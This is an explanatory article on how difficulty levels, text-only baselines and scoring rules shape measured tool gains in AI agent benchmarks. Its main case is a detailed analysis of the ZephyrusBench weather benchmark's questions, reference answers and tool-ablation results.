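# Difficulty gaps in benchmarks for tool-using AI agents, from easy lookups to hard forecasting

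## What a benchmark with difficulty levels measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. Many recent ones test agents, which are language models that call tools or run code in a loop, reading the results before they answer. These benchmarks often sort their tasks into difficulty levels (easy, medium and hard, or 1, 2 and 3) and give a score for each. They also often compare the agent with a language model that has no tools.

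On some benchmarks, tools give agents a very large advantage on simple lookups but a much smaller one, or none at all, at the hardest level, where one might expect tools to matter most. ZephyrusBench, the set of 2,230 weather questions introduced in *Zephyrus* (2025), is a prominent example. This pattern sometimes reflects the limits of the agents, but it can also come from how the benchmark's makers defined "hard", from the scoring rule, or from questions that nobody could answer reliably.

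### Agents and text-only baselines

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program, usually called a harness, that runs the code the model writes and returns the output as text.

Suppose an agent with an archive of weather records is asked for the highest temperature in Lisbon on 14 July 2019. The model writes a few lines of code that open the archive, pick the point nearest Lisbon and take the day's maximum of a variable named "temperature". The harness runs the code, which fails because the variable is actually named "2m_temperature". With the error message in its input, the model corrects the name and submits the code again. This time the output is 304.65. That cannot be degrees Celsius, so the model treats it as kelvin, subtracts 273.15 and answers 31.5 °C.

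Designs differ in how many times they repeat this loop. *Zephyrus* includes one system that generates its code in a single step and another that runs code, inspects the output and refines the code over several rounds. Extra rounds add time and expense, and they don't reliably improve accuracy. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of 161 questions about scientific images, the models had code execution and image-inspection tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, but scored 60% to Sol's 59%.

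An agent's score alone does not show how much the tools contributed. A language model's training text includes plenty about Lisbon's climate, so the model could guess 30 °C for a July afternoon without opening any archive. Whether that guess earns a point depends on the correctness rule, which determines whether an answer counts as right or wrong. If the rule accepts anything within 5% of the reference answer (the answer that the benchmark treats as true), figures from about 29.9 to 33.1 °C pass, so a guess of 30 would earn the point but a guess of 29 would not.

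In the text-only baseline, the agent's model, or a similar one, answers the same questions with no tools and no access to the data. Its score reflects memory, reasoning and luck. The tool gain is the agent's score minus the baseline's score on the same tasks, in percentage points. It can be negative because tools introduce new errors. For example, an agent may read the wrong variable or misjudge the time zone, then report the result instead of a sensible guess.

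### How one headline figure hides several gains

Take an invented benchmark of 180 tasks at three levels.

| Level | Tasks | Baseline correct | Agent correct | Tool gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 16 (20%) | 72 (90%) | 70 points |
| Medium | 50 | 10 (20%) | 25 (50%) | 30 points |
| Hard | 50 | 5 (10%) | 6 (12%) | 2 points |
| All | 180 | 31 (17.2%) | 103 (57.2%) | 40 points |

Tools raise the overall score by 40 points, but no single level has a gain close to that. Of the 72 extra correct answers with tools, 56 come from the easy level and one comes from the hard level. Tools therefore help little with hard tasks, which the bottom row alone doesn't show.

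The overall gain is an average of the gains per level, weighted by the number of tasks:

(80 × 70 + 50 × 30 + 50 × 2) / 180 = 40

If both systems stay the same but the mix changes to 30 easy tasks, 50 medium and 100 hard, the sum becomes (30 × 70 + 50 × 30 + 100 × 2) / 180, or about 21 points. If each level counts equally, the figure is 34. All three numbers correctly describe the same agent and the same baseline. They differ because of how the benchmark's makers chose to mix or weight the levels, and that choice may have had more to do with convenience than with any view about which tasks matter. A program can produce lookups in bulk by changing the place and the date, whereas a research problem may take an expert days to write.

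### Four meanings of "hard"

The explanation for the 2-point gain in the hard row depends in large part on what the benchmark's makers meant by "hard". Benchmark makers use the word in at least four ways, sometimes within one benchmark, and these meanings lead to quite different expectations about how much tools will help.

**More steps are needed.** GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, grades its questions largely by how many steps they take. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and any mistake makes the answer wrong, it succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 77% of five-step tasks and 36% of twenty-step tasks. A model without tools may score close to zero on all of them, so the tool gain should shrink from level to level but stay well above zero. For the gain to fall to 2 points, the tasks would need about 76 steps at that reliability, or five steps that each succeed only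 46% of the time. The real decline is probably gentler, because an agent can notice and fix a mistake, as in the Lisbon example.

The number of steps is also an awkward measure of difficulty, because work that is laborious for a person may be trivial for a model. Bercovich (2026), a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, writes in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* that models can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, where a person would need days. Elapsed time is no better a guide to difficulty. One of Bercovich's tasks, installing Windows XP inside an emulator, allowed the agent two hours, but the installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes of that. For Bercovich, real difficulty lies in the conceptual work of finding an approach and working out what went wrong when it fails.

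**A model without tools fails.** The Lisbon question is hard in this sense, because hardly anyone remembers the temperature on an arbitrary day. Tools should produce a large gain on such tasks, almost by construction, because the baseline is near zero and the tools supply the missing information. If benchmark makers sorted their tasks this way, the gain would tend to rise from level to level, the reverse of the invented table. So the same lookup can count as easy on one benchmark, because it takes one step, and as hard on another, because no model can do it from memory.

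**When all tested systems fail**, the measured gain from tools is about zero, however useful the tools may be elsewhere. In a recent example, every leading agent had a pass rate of 0% on the hardest tier of ALE, a benchmark of long agent tasks, according to BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*. No text-only baseline can score below 0%, so the tool gain on that tier could not be positive. The 0% applies only to that tier, not to the whole benchmark. On ALE-CLI, a part of ALE restricted to the command line, the best agent passed 25.2% of the tasks.

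A score of zero for every system also leaves the cause unclear. The tasks may require an idea that no system had, but Bercovich describes other causes, such as a checker that rejects an answer for including a dollar sign where it expects a plain number, or instructions that omit knowledge needed to solve the task. Better data and better forecasting models would fix neither problem. Some benchmark makers also include a task only if models have failed it, so the failures partly result from how the tasks were selected.

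**The available information does not settle the answer.** Suppose the question is whether it will rain at noon in a certain town three weeks from now, and that it rains there at noon on 30% of days. If the current state of the atmosphere does not help predict the weather that far ahead, the best answer is "no", which is right 70% of the time. An agent with every forecasting model would score 70%, and so would a language model that knows only the local climate, so the expected gain from tools is zero. A forecast does improve the odds for tomorrow's rain, so the gain should be positive there and shrink as the forecast reaches further ahead. Unlike the other kinds of difficulty, this one would remain even with a better agent. Only better observations or forecasts could remove it, and those have limits too.

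Whichever meaning of difficulty the makers choose, people usually assign the labels, and their judgement does not consistently predict which tasks are difficult for models. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 prompts that are straightforward for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed on every repeat and every close variant of a question. Agents can also fail at things that are easy for people. Bercovich recalls GPT-5 opening files in nano, a simple text editor, and getting stuck because it could not operate the program. A low score on an "easy" level may therefore come from something no human labeller would have considered an obstacle. For this reason, Bercovich treats trials on real models as the best diagnostic of difficulty, but refuses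 to define difficulty as model failure.

### Default answers and floor effects

Two further ideas help to tell these cases apart.

A default answer is an answer that a system can give without looking at the data, such as "no event", "no change" or "true". If 85 of 100 questions about extreme weather have "no event" as their reference answer, then "no event" is the natural default. The default-answer score is what a system earns by giving that answer every time:

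85 / 100 = 85%

A text-only baseline that always predicts no storm answers 85 of the 100 questions correctly, which leaves the agent at most 15 points to gain. The agent can also easily score below the baseline. If it detects 10 of the 15 storms and raises false alarms on 20 of the 85 quiet cases, it answers 10 + 65 = 75 questions correctly, for a tool gain of −10 points. Anyone who wants storm warnings might well prefer the agent, since the baseline detects no storms, but a rule that counts only right answers penalizes a missed storm the same as a false alarm.

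A floor effect occurs when two systems score alike because the tasks are too hard for either to score at all. With one correct answer in 50 for the agent and none for the baseline, the gain is:

1/50 − 0/50 = 2 points

An agent that answers 87 out of 100 questions correctly, against a default-answer score of 85, also has a gain of 2 points, but the two situations have little in common. Two systems that score near the floor are failing at something that may well be possible, while two that score near the default-answer score may be doing little more than picking the most common outcome, which their high scores conceal. The tool gain can be interpreted only alongside the two scores used to calculate it and, for questions with few possible answers, the default-answer score.

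### A current comparison: Humanity's Last Exam

AI developers still publish scores with and without tools on tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it with a large group of contributors because models had scored above 90% on popular older tests, which left little room to measure progress. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the test.

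Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scored 74.2% on the exam with tools, compared with 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table has no scores without tools, so readers can't use it to calculate how much any of the models gained from them.

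Claude Mythos Preview, an older Anthropic model from April 2026, has scores both with and without tools. A web summary of its test results, titled *Humanity's Last Exam* after the exam, gives 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a gain of 7.9 points, or about 200 of the 2,500 questions. The 17.4-point gap between the older model's 56.8% and Fable 5.2's 74.2% combines the effect of tools with the effect of a newer model, so it should not be called a tool gain.

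Even within one model, several changes together produced the 7.9-point gain. The version with tools could search the web, open pages and run code. It could also work for up to three million tokens (the word fragments that models process), with the harness condensing the accumulated material every 50,000 tokens. The two scores cannot show how much of the gain came from search, calculation or working longer.

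Anthropic also tried to keep online discussions of the exam from inflating the gain. It blocked web sources known to contain them, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed every transcript for answers that seemed to come from such sources. Anthropic counted confirmed cases as wrong.

The whole package recovered less than a fifth of the 43.2 points that Mythos Preview missed without tools. The gain is probably modest because, as Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes, the questions were written so that a quick internet search does not answer them. A search tool can find background material, but the model still has to do the expert's reasoning itself. A floor effect cannot explain the modest gain, since the model answered more than half of the questions without any tools. Unpredictable answers cannot explain it either, since the same description says that every question has a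 known, unambiguous solution.

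## How a weather benchmark generates its questions and answers

For easy lookup questions on ZephyrusBench, code computes the reference answer from the same weather data that the agent can open. For many of the hard questions, the reference answer comes from a disaster database, a report by human forecasters or a run of a climate simulator, so an agent can analyse its data correctly and still disagree with it.

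The final *ZephyrusBench* dataset (Varambally, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) has 2,230 questions of 49 types, which the team divides into 793 easy, 472 medium and 965 hard questions. The team, based at the University of California, San Diego, posted a first version in October 2025 with 2,158 questions of 46 types. The final version of the paper, *Zephyrus*, appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

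### The weather record

The questions are based on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. According to *DAMBench* (2025), ERA5 combines a model's forecasts with observations from satellites, weather balloons, surface stations, aircraft and buoys. It estimates temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point on a global grid, including the many points without instruments. The full record is hourly, starts in 1940 and has a grid spacing of about 31 km.

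Varambally and colleagues use a coarser copy from *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for forecasting models. It has one value every six hours and every 1.5 degrees of latitude and longitude, and their questions draw on the years 1979 to 2022. Four variables describe the surface (air temperature, sea-level pressure and two components of the wind), and five describe the air at 13 pressure levels. A single moment therefore consists of

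121 × 240 × (4 + 5 × 13) = 2,003,760

numbers, where 121 × 240 is the size of the grid. A language model can't usefully read that much as text, so an agent has to write code to examine it. The nine variables do not include precipitation or sea surface temperature, although some of the hard questions concern them.

One sample question in the code repository for *Zephyrus* asks for the median temperature over 42 hours in Rîşcani, a town in Moldova. The answer is 292.86 K, or 19.7 °C. The grid is coarse, with neighbouring points there about 170 km apart from north to south and 110 km from east to west, so this figure is closer to a regional average than to a thermometer reading in the town. That does little harm to the benchmark, since the agent reads the same grid as the code that computed the answer.

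For questions about the future, a more important caveat in *WeatherBench 2* is that a forecast starting from ERA5 has some information that a forecaster working in real time would lack. ERA5 estimates the weather at midnight UTC using observations from up to nine hours later. Forecasts that start from ERA5 at midnight or noon perform better than those that start at 6:00 or 18:00, when ERA5 uses observations from no more than three hours later.

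### Filling in the blanks

Each question type has a template. One of the simplest in *Zephyrus* is "Which {geofeature} experienced the {extremum_direction} average {variable}?" A program fills each blank with a random value. In the published example, the result is "Which continent experienced the highest average Surface temperature?" The program also picks a period, in this case a single moment, and attaches the weather data for it.

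A graduate student's code then computes the answer. It finds the grid points in each continent, averages the temperature over them and compares the averages. Africa is the warmest, at 303.5 K (30.4 °C), so the reference answer is "Africa". The agent receives the question and the data and has to write code that does much the same thing.

Even with the word "continent" fixed, one template can produce more than a million questions by combining two directions, nine variables and about 64,000 six-hour steps. In the first version of the benchmark, five templates supplied all 699 easy questions, about 140 each. A large number of questions therefore doesn't necessarily test a wide range of skills, and an agent that misreads one template may miss every question built from it.

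Random filling also produces questions that a model can answer without data. Another sample in the repository asks which continent had the lowest temperature. Most people would guess the correct answer, Antarctica, which had a low of 205.5 K (−67.7 °C).

Code computes the answers, so anyone can reproduce them, but they also depend on choices that the question's wording may not specify. On a latitude-longitude grid, cells shrink toward the poles, and a cell at 60° north covers half the area of one at the equator. A plain average counts both cells equally, while an area-weighted average gives the smaller cell half the weight. An agent that uses the wrong average can miss the reference answer even if its code works as intended. The team seems to have made at least one such description more precise. Its first task list describes a question type as the difference in "mean" values between two regions,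 and the final version describes it as the difference in "area-weighted mean".

In *HVR-Met*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built part of a smaller weather benchmark in a similar way. A language model words the questions, expert-grade programs compute the answers, and experienced meteorologists review the items. The 150 calculation questions cover 30 meteorological indices, an average of five per index. Such a set takes more expert work per question, but no single formula can dominate the score.

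### Templates from weather reports

Graduate students working with a domain expert devised 19 of the 49 question types. The team produced nearly all the others with a pipeline it calls semi-synthetic. A language model reads weather texts and picks out claims about changes, trends, extremes or relationships between variables. The pipeline turns each claim into a template with blanks for place, period and variable. A language model then writes code that can test any filled-in version against ERA5. People review the results for scientific interest and check the code.

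For example, a report might include the observation that the strongest winds over the Pacific were farther north than those over the Atlantic. The matching template is a question about whether the maximum of a variable occurs at a higher latitude in one region than in another. The same template might also be used to generate a question about whether the highest temperature in Canada occurs farther north than the highest temperature in Scandinavia.

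For nearly all of these questions, the agent gets data up to a certain moment and has to forecast the weather at a later one. The benchmark's code computes the reference answer from the ERA5 record of that later moment, so the reference is what happened, within the accuracy of ERA5. Even if the agent's code is flawless, its answer will be wrong if the forecast is too far off.

The human review can catch faulty code and pointless questions, but it is less able to ensure that the questions resemble those meteorologists ask. A forecaster writes down a claim because it mattered that day, and filling in the questions at random loses the circumstances that made it matter.

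### True claims and negated claims

In one semi-synthetic question type, the agent has to decide whether 24 hours of weather data from the date of a real report support a claim from that report. GPT-4.1 mini extracted the claims from monthly meteorological reports that NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, published between 1988 and 2024. The original claims count as true, and a language model negated original claims to make false ones. People then checked that the claims were clear and verifiable and that the negations were correct.

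The label "true" comes from the report, whereas for the template questions it would come from a calculation. In the published true example, the claim is that a jet stream of more than 150 knots (about 77 metres per second) will cross the east central United States. The agent can compute wind speeds from the data, but each value on a coarse grid represents a wide area, which tends to flatten peaks. A jet that reached 155 knots in the forecasters' data might reach only 145 on this grid, and an agent that took the claim literally would answer "false" and be marked wrong.

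The published false example is harder to check. The report expected heavy precipitation across western Washington and into British Columbia, and the negated claim predicts dry conditions with minimal precipitation. The data don't include precipitation measurements, so the agent has to infer precipitation from humidity, wind and pressure. The two claims also aren't exact opposites, since both would be wrong if light rain fell. Both published examples are based on what forecasters expected, so even an original claim that the benchmark counts as true may not match the weather that followed.

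### Reference answers from outside the data

The benchmark takes the answers to its extreme weather questions from EM-DAT, an international disaster database. The agent sees recent global weather data and has to name the places where a storm, heat wave or cold wave is under way or will occur within a given number of hours. The reference answer is the set of events that EM-DAT lists for that time. Because EM-DAT records reported harm rather than every weather extreme, it may have no entry for a violent storm over empty ocean but a long one for a weaker storm over a crowded coast.

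An example in *Zephyrus* illustrates the difference. An agent built on GPT-5.2 had data up to 13 December 2003 and had to predict extreme events over the next 42 hours. It ran a forecast and found a deep low heading for the Bering Sea, with a central pressure of 952 hectopascals, well below the location's 1st percentile of 968. The agent named Russia and, because of Alaska, the United States. The reference answer was a storm that affected 16 US states, including Texas, California and Maryland.

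Varambally and colleagues treat this as a failure of the agent, which looked only at the deepest low on the globe and never examined the storm farther south. That is fair, but the low it found was extreme by the standard of the data. The timing also made the storm harder to find, because the reference answer places it roughly 42 to 66 hours ahead, and a 42-hour forecast ends about when it begins. Because the scoring compares lists of countries, "United States" alone would have matched the reference, even if the agent meant only the Alaskan storm.

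Three other question types require a written report: a three-month global outlook for temperature and precipitation, a discussion of the weather over the continental United States, and an update on the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, the irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific. The reference answers are official reports. The appendix to *Zephyrus* lists NOAA's climate reports, forecast discussions from the US National Weather Service and bulletins from the World Meteorological Organization as the sources. The main text instead cites a NOAA forecast page and seasonal outlooks from IRI, a climate institute at Columbia University.

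Human forecasters could draw on information that the agent lacks. For instance, sea surface temperature is central to El Niño, but the agent has only the air temperature two metres above the water as a substitute. Also, many of the statements in the forecasters' reports are predictions. If the forecasters expected a wet spring and it turned out dry, an agent that correctly predicted a dry one would lose credit.

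Two other types of question use a simulator, a simplified model of the atmosphere with a grid spacing of about 3.5 degrees and eight vertical layers. One type asks how the weather would change after a specified disturbance, such as extra warmth in one place. Code runs the simulator with and without the disturbance and takes the difference as the reference answer. The other type gives the agent a finished simulation and asks which setting, between 0 and 1, produced it. The agent can use the same simulator, so it can in principle reproduce these answers. The real atmosphere might respond differently from the simulator.

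### Turning an answer into right or wrong

Models answer in sentences, so scoring starts with two steps. GPT-4.1 mini checks whether the response contains a relevant answer, right or wrong. Another prompt to a language model then extracts the answer, such as "Africa". Code matches place names to a standard list, so "USA" counts as "United States of America". The rule for judging correctness depends on the type of answer.

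| Type of answer | Correct if |
|---|---|
| Value of a weather variable | The error is below 0.05 standard deviations of that variable |
| Distance, area, coordinate or simulation result | The relative error is below 5% (if the reference is 0, the answer is within 0.05 of it) |
| Single place | The names match, with some tolerance for spelling |
| List of places with extreme or unusual weather | The earth mover's distance is below 100 km, or both lists are empty |
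| Time | The match is exact |
| Yes/no or true/false | The match is exact |
| Written report | The discussion score is above 0.5 |

The standard deviation in the first rule is the variable's spread across the whole dataset. If it is 20 K for surface temperature, the tolerance is 1 K. A 5% relative rule would be far too lax here, because 5% of 303.5 K is about 15 K, so any answer from 15 °C to 45 °C would pass. Tang and colleagues use a 5% relative rule for their calculation questions, so how strictly those are graded depends on the index and its unit.

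The 1 K tolerance is the same everywhere, but the weather is much steadier in some places than in others. Suppose a model looks up no data and always answers with the average temperature for the place, season and hour. If temperatures there follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 K, the model passes about 20% of the time. In a tropical location with a standard deviation of 1 K, it passes about 68% of the time.

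Guessing works less well for the simulator's setting. If the true settings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always answers 0.5 is right about 5% of the time. The 5% tolerance grows with the true value, so always answering 0.95 does better, at about 9.5%. For questions about times, an answer six hours off is as wrong as one days off. If a period has seven time steps, a random pick is right one time in seven.

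The earth mover's distance treats a list of places as sand spread evenly over their area, and measures how far the sand must travel on average to turn one list into the other. If the reference names one country, and the agent names that country plus another of the same size 1,000 km away, half of the sand has to move 1,000 km. The distance is then 500 km, five times the 100 km limit, so in practice the two lists have to agree almost exactly. When both lists are empty, there is no sand to move, which is why the special rule is needed. Under that rule, a system that always predicts "no event" earns a point whenever the database has none.

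Written reports need a more elaborate score. A language model splits the answer and the reference into individual points. For each point in the answer, it estimates the probability that the reference supports it, refutes it or is neutral. It then does the same in the other direction, checking each point in the reference against the answer. The score combines the two results:

Precision = Σ P(supported) / (Σ P(supported) + Σ P(refuted))

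Recall = Σ P(supported) / N

Discussion score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision covers the answer's points, except those with at least a 50% probability of being neutral. Recall covers all N points in the reference. Suppose the reference clearly supports three of the answer's points and refutes one, for a precision of 0.75. If the answer covers four of the reference's ten points, recall is 0.4 and the score is 0.52, a pass. If it covers only three, the score is 0.43, a fail. Even an answer with no errors has to cover more than a third of the reference's points to pass, which is demanding when some of them depend on information the agent never had. The scores are less certain than a comparison of two numbers because every step relies on a language model's judgement.

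### Levels based on tool use

Varambally and colleagues set the levels by how complex the required tool use is. Easy questions are mostly simple lookups and calculations, medium ones add forecasts or longer analyses, and the hard level includes extreme events, written reports, simulator questions and claim checking. The levels roughly follow the number of steps a task needs, but the source of the reference answers also changes between them. A low score at the hard level may therefore reflect weak reasoning, missing information or a mismatch between the weather data and the outside source. Lucky guesses can also raise scores at the hard level, because a fifth of its questions in the first version were true-or-false claims, which random guessing gets right half the time.

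Anyone with the team's code and about 550 GB of disk space for the weather data can generate new questions, which is useful if the released ones appeared in models' training data. For lookups, the new answers are as reliable as the old ones because the same code computes them. New questions about extreme events or written reports are harder to produce in bulk because each needs a suitable disaster record or an official report.

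Every forecasting question, even a newly generated one, is about weather from 2022 or earlier, so a model might remember a famous storm instead of predicting it. The team makes this harder by replacing dates with numbered time steps, but the dates are easy to recover. The weather file starts in 1959, so step 54746, the one in the continent example, is noon UTC on 21 June 1996. Tang and colleagues avoided the problem in their 100 full extreme-weather cases by choosing only events after the knowledge cutoffs of the models they tested.

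## What data, code and a forecasting model add at each level

Tools raised GPT-5-Mini's score on the final version of ZephyrusBench from 17.0% to 61.2%. This 44.2-point gain is the largest in *Zephyrus*, and the smallest is 27.8 points. On easy questions, most of the gain comes from the weather data and a tool that finds places on the map. On medium questions, the forecasting model matters most. It also helps with hard questions, but agents get most of those wrong even when the forecasts are perfect.

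### Five tools and two agents

The agents write Python code, which can use five tools.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Weather data | Gives access to the ERA5 records that come with the question |
| Geolocator | Converts place names to coordinates and back, and finds the grid points inside a region |
| Forecaster | Runs Stormer, a neural network that predicts the weather from a given starting state |
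| Simulator | Runs a simplified model of the atmosphere, mainly for "what if" questions |
| Climatology | Looks up averages, extremes and percentiles for 1979 to 2000, for example for a particular day of the year |

Varambally and colleagues instruct the agents to use the forecaster for any question about the future and warn them that it is reliable for two weeks at most.

The Direct agent writes one complete program, and whatever the program returns is the answer. If the program crashes, the agent reads the error message and tries again, up to 20 times, but it cannot reconsider the result of a program that ran. The Reflective agent reads the output of each run and then decides whether to run more code or answer, for up to 20 rounds.

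The team tested both agents with GPT-5.2, GPT-5-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. In the text-only baseline, each model received the question and a description of the data, such as variable names, but none of the values. Models were not allowed to decline, and the prompt listed replies such as "Without data I cannot answer this question" as unacceptable. This makes the baseline more informative, because a model that declined every question would score zero, and any agent would look good by comparison.

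The prompt also limited answers to one or two sentences, apparently even for written reports. A pass requires covering roughly a third of the points in a forecaster's report, which an answer that short can hardly do, so part of the agents' advantage on reports may come from being free to write more.

| Model | Text-only | Direct | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 17.0% | 58.5% | 61.2% |
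| GPT-5.2 | 17.6% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13.3% | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.7% | 56.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.4% | 51.2% | 44.2% |

Some of these differences come more from unusable answers than from wrong ones. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b gave a valid answer to only 68.8% of the questions, despite the prompt. If it had been as accurate on the rest, its baseline would have been 19.3% instead of 13.3%, and the Reflective agent's gain would have been 36.9 points instead of 42.9.

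With Qwen3-30B, the Reflective agent scored 7 points lower than the Direct agent, but only 83.6% of its responses contained a valid answer, compared with 96.3% for the Direct agent. Among valid answers, both agents were correct about 53% of the time.

With the three OpenAI models, the Reflective agent did better by 0.8 to 2.7 points. The difference may be small partly because the agent seldom reflected much. With GPT-5.2, it averaged 1.4 turns per question, compared with 1.1 for the Direct agent, so it finished most questions in a single turn.

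### Large differences within each level

Across the five models, the agents answered 76.2% to 90.9% of easy questions correctly, 49.3% to 63.5% of medium ones and 14.2% to 37.7% of hard ones. UC San Diego's *New AI Agent Could Transform How Scientists Study Weather and Climate* summarizes the pattern by saying that the agent was good at finding places with specific weather conditions and at forecasting for a given place and time, but struggled to find extreme weather and to write reports.

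Behind the averages are large differences between question types. One type of medium question involves identifying places that had unusual weather compared with a historical baseline. GPT-5.2's Reflective agent answered all of these correctly, while the text-only baseline scored 2.4%. A similar-sounding medium type involves finding where a variable exceeds its usual range. On these questions, the agent scored 13.7% and the text-only baseline scored 11.8%, a difference of about one question.

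All ten combinations of model and agent scored between 11.8% and 15.7% on that second type. *Zephyrus* doesn't explain why, but when different models do equally badly on one question type and nearly perfectly on a similar one, the cause is probably something they share, such as the wording or the code that computes the reference answer.

On other medium questions, the scoring rule and the quality of the forecast both limit the score. When asked for a variable's value at a later time, the Reflective agent with GPT-5.2 had a median error of 0.05 standard deviations, which is also the threshold for a pass, so about half of its answers were close to the threshold or beyond it. For surface temperature, that threshold might be about 1 K, and a forecast that close would be good enough for most purposes. The text-only model's median error was 0.66 standard deviations, or about 13 K on the same scale.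 The tools therefore improved these answers far more than a count of right and wrong answers shows.

At the hard level, the agents were little better than chance at checking claims from weather reports. There were 200 claims, half of which appear to be true. The GPT-5.2 agents accepted 17 true claims and 13 false ones, so they labelled 104 correctly, or 52%. They rejected most true claims, perhaps because coarse weather data seldom confirms a forecaster's exact wording.

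GPT-5.2's Reflective agent came close to passing on two types of written report. Its median discussion score was 0.46 for forecasts for the continental United States and 0.49 for El Niño updates, against a pass mark of 0.5. On the three-month global outlook, its average was 0.04, and no model did better. The forecasting model covers only the first two weeks of those three months.

Two other results at this level have little to do with the quality of the data. On questions about future extreme events, the same agent scored 17.1%, below the text-only baseline's 28.6%, because "no event" is a fairly safe answer there. On questions about how a disturbance would change the weather, the agent never called the simulator, even though the reference answers come from it.

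### Removing one tool at a time

Varambally and colleagues measured what each tool contributes by removing the tools one by one from the Reflective agent. They ran these tests with gpt-oss-120b on half of the benchmark's questions. In another run, they left the agent with only the geolocator and the climatology tool.

| Tools available | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 86.3% | 62.0% | 28.7% | 56.7% |
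| No climatology | 74.1% | 58.6% | 27.2% | 50.8% |
| No forecaster | 84.9% | 28.4% | 16.0% | 44.3% |
| No geolocator | 42.9% | 49.5% | 27.0% | 37.2% |
| No simulator | 87.0% | 62.5% | 25.4% | 55.6% |
| Only geolocator and climatology | 13.4% | 37.0% | 15.2% | 18.6% |

An agent whose only tools cover place names and historical averages resembles a text-only model, although it can still look up what is normal for a place. The agent with all five tools scored 72.9 points higher than that one on easy questions, 25.0 points higher on medium ones and 13.5 points higher on hard ones.

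Without the geolocator, the score on easy questions fell from 86.3% to 42.9%. An agent can often remember a city's rough coordinates, but it needs a region's outline to find the average over a country or sea. The climatology tool also matters at this level, since two of the seven easy question types are about departures from normal. The forecaster made almost no difference, as expected for questions about weather already in the data.

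On medium questions, removing the forecaster cut the score from 62.0% to 28.4%, even lower than the 37.0% for the agent that had no weather data. This may be because the agent missing only the forecaster could still use the simulator. A simplified atmosphere is poorly suited to predicting the weather on a particular day, and historical averages may be a better guess. Guessing works fairly well here because about a third of the medium questions have a yes-or-no answer.

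Hard scores vary even between runs of the same agent. The team ran the agent with all its tools three times and got 28.7%, 26.2% and 24.3%. The top row of the table shows the best of these runs. The scores without climatology, the geolocator or the simulator all fall within the range of the three runs, so there is no clear sign that any of those tools helped with hard questions. The score without the forecaster, 16.0%, is far below that range.

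The same repeat runs weaken one of the paper's findings. Easy and medium scores rose slightly without the simulator, to 87.0% and 62.5%, and Varambally and colleagues suggest that the agent sometimes picks the simulator when it should use the forecaster. That may well happen, but both scores also occurred in repeat runs with all five tools.

The team looked more closely at two types of forecasting question. Without the simulator, the score rose from 33.3% to 38.1% on one type and from 33.3% to 50.0% on the other. These percentages fit samples of 21 and 6 questions, so each increase would be one extra correct answer. On the larger sample, removing the climatology tool produced the same increase.

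### Perfect forecasts and a likely mix-up

*Zephyrus* replaced Stormer with a perfect forecaster, a test tool that returns what really happened, to separate forecast error from the agent's own mistakes. This raised gpt-oss-120b's score on medium questions from 60.5% to 83.2%, but its score on hard questions fell from 37.8% to 34.7%. The paper therefore concludes that language models need better reasoning and more knowledge of meteorology to do well on hard questions.

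The scores for the ordinary forecaster appear to come from a different model. The first two rows below show the published comparison, and the others show results from elsewhere in the paper. The last column is the average distance between the places in the agent's answer and those in the reference answer.

| Test of the Reflective agent | All | Easy | Medium | Hard | Location accuracy | Distance (km) |
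|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster, under the name gpt-oss-120b | 63.3% | 86.3% | 83.2% | 34.7% | 77.8% | 1,841 |
| Ordinary forecaster, under the name gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 88.7% | 60.5% | 37.8% | 87.9% | 1,486 |
| GPT-5-Mini, main results | 61.2% | | | | 87.9% | 1,486 |
| gpt-oss-120b, main results | 56.2% | | | | 78.3% | 1,472 |
| gpt-oss-120b, mean of three repeat runs | 55.4% | 86.3% | 60.7% | 26.4% | 73.4% | 1,688 |

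The ordinary-forecaster row has the same location accuracy and distance as GPT-5-Mini's main results, and the overall scores differ by only 0.1 points. The row doesn't match gpt-oss-120b, whose hard score never exceeded 28.7% in the repeat runs.

The perfect-forecaster row, by contrast, does look like gpt-oss-120b's. Location accuracy differs by about 10 points between the two published rows, even though a new forecaster should barely affect it, because it covers questions about weather already in the data.

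The comparison is therefore probably between gpt-oss-120b with perfect forecasts and GPT-5-Mini with ordinary ones. This is an inference from the published tables, and the final paper contains no correction.

If the inference is right, the proper comparison is with the repeat runs of gpt-oss-120b. On that comparison, perfect forecasts raised the hard score by 8.3 points, from an average of 26.4% to 34.7%, or about 40 of the roughly 480 hard questions in the half-size test. The medium gain hardly changes, at 22.5 points instead of 22.7. The easy score stays at 86.3%, as expected for questions that need no forecast.

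A gain on hard questions would also fit the tool-removal test better. Removing the forecaster lowered the hard score by 12.7 points, so better forecasts should help at least a little. The perfect forecaster had only one run, though, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

A weaker form of the team's conclusion holds either way. Even with perfect forecasts, the agent missed about 65% of the hard questions, so forecast error can't explain those failures. Weak reasoning is one possible cause, but not the only one, because many of the reference answers come from outside the weather data.

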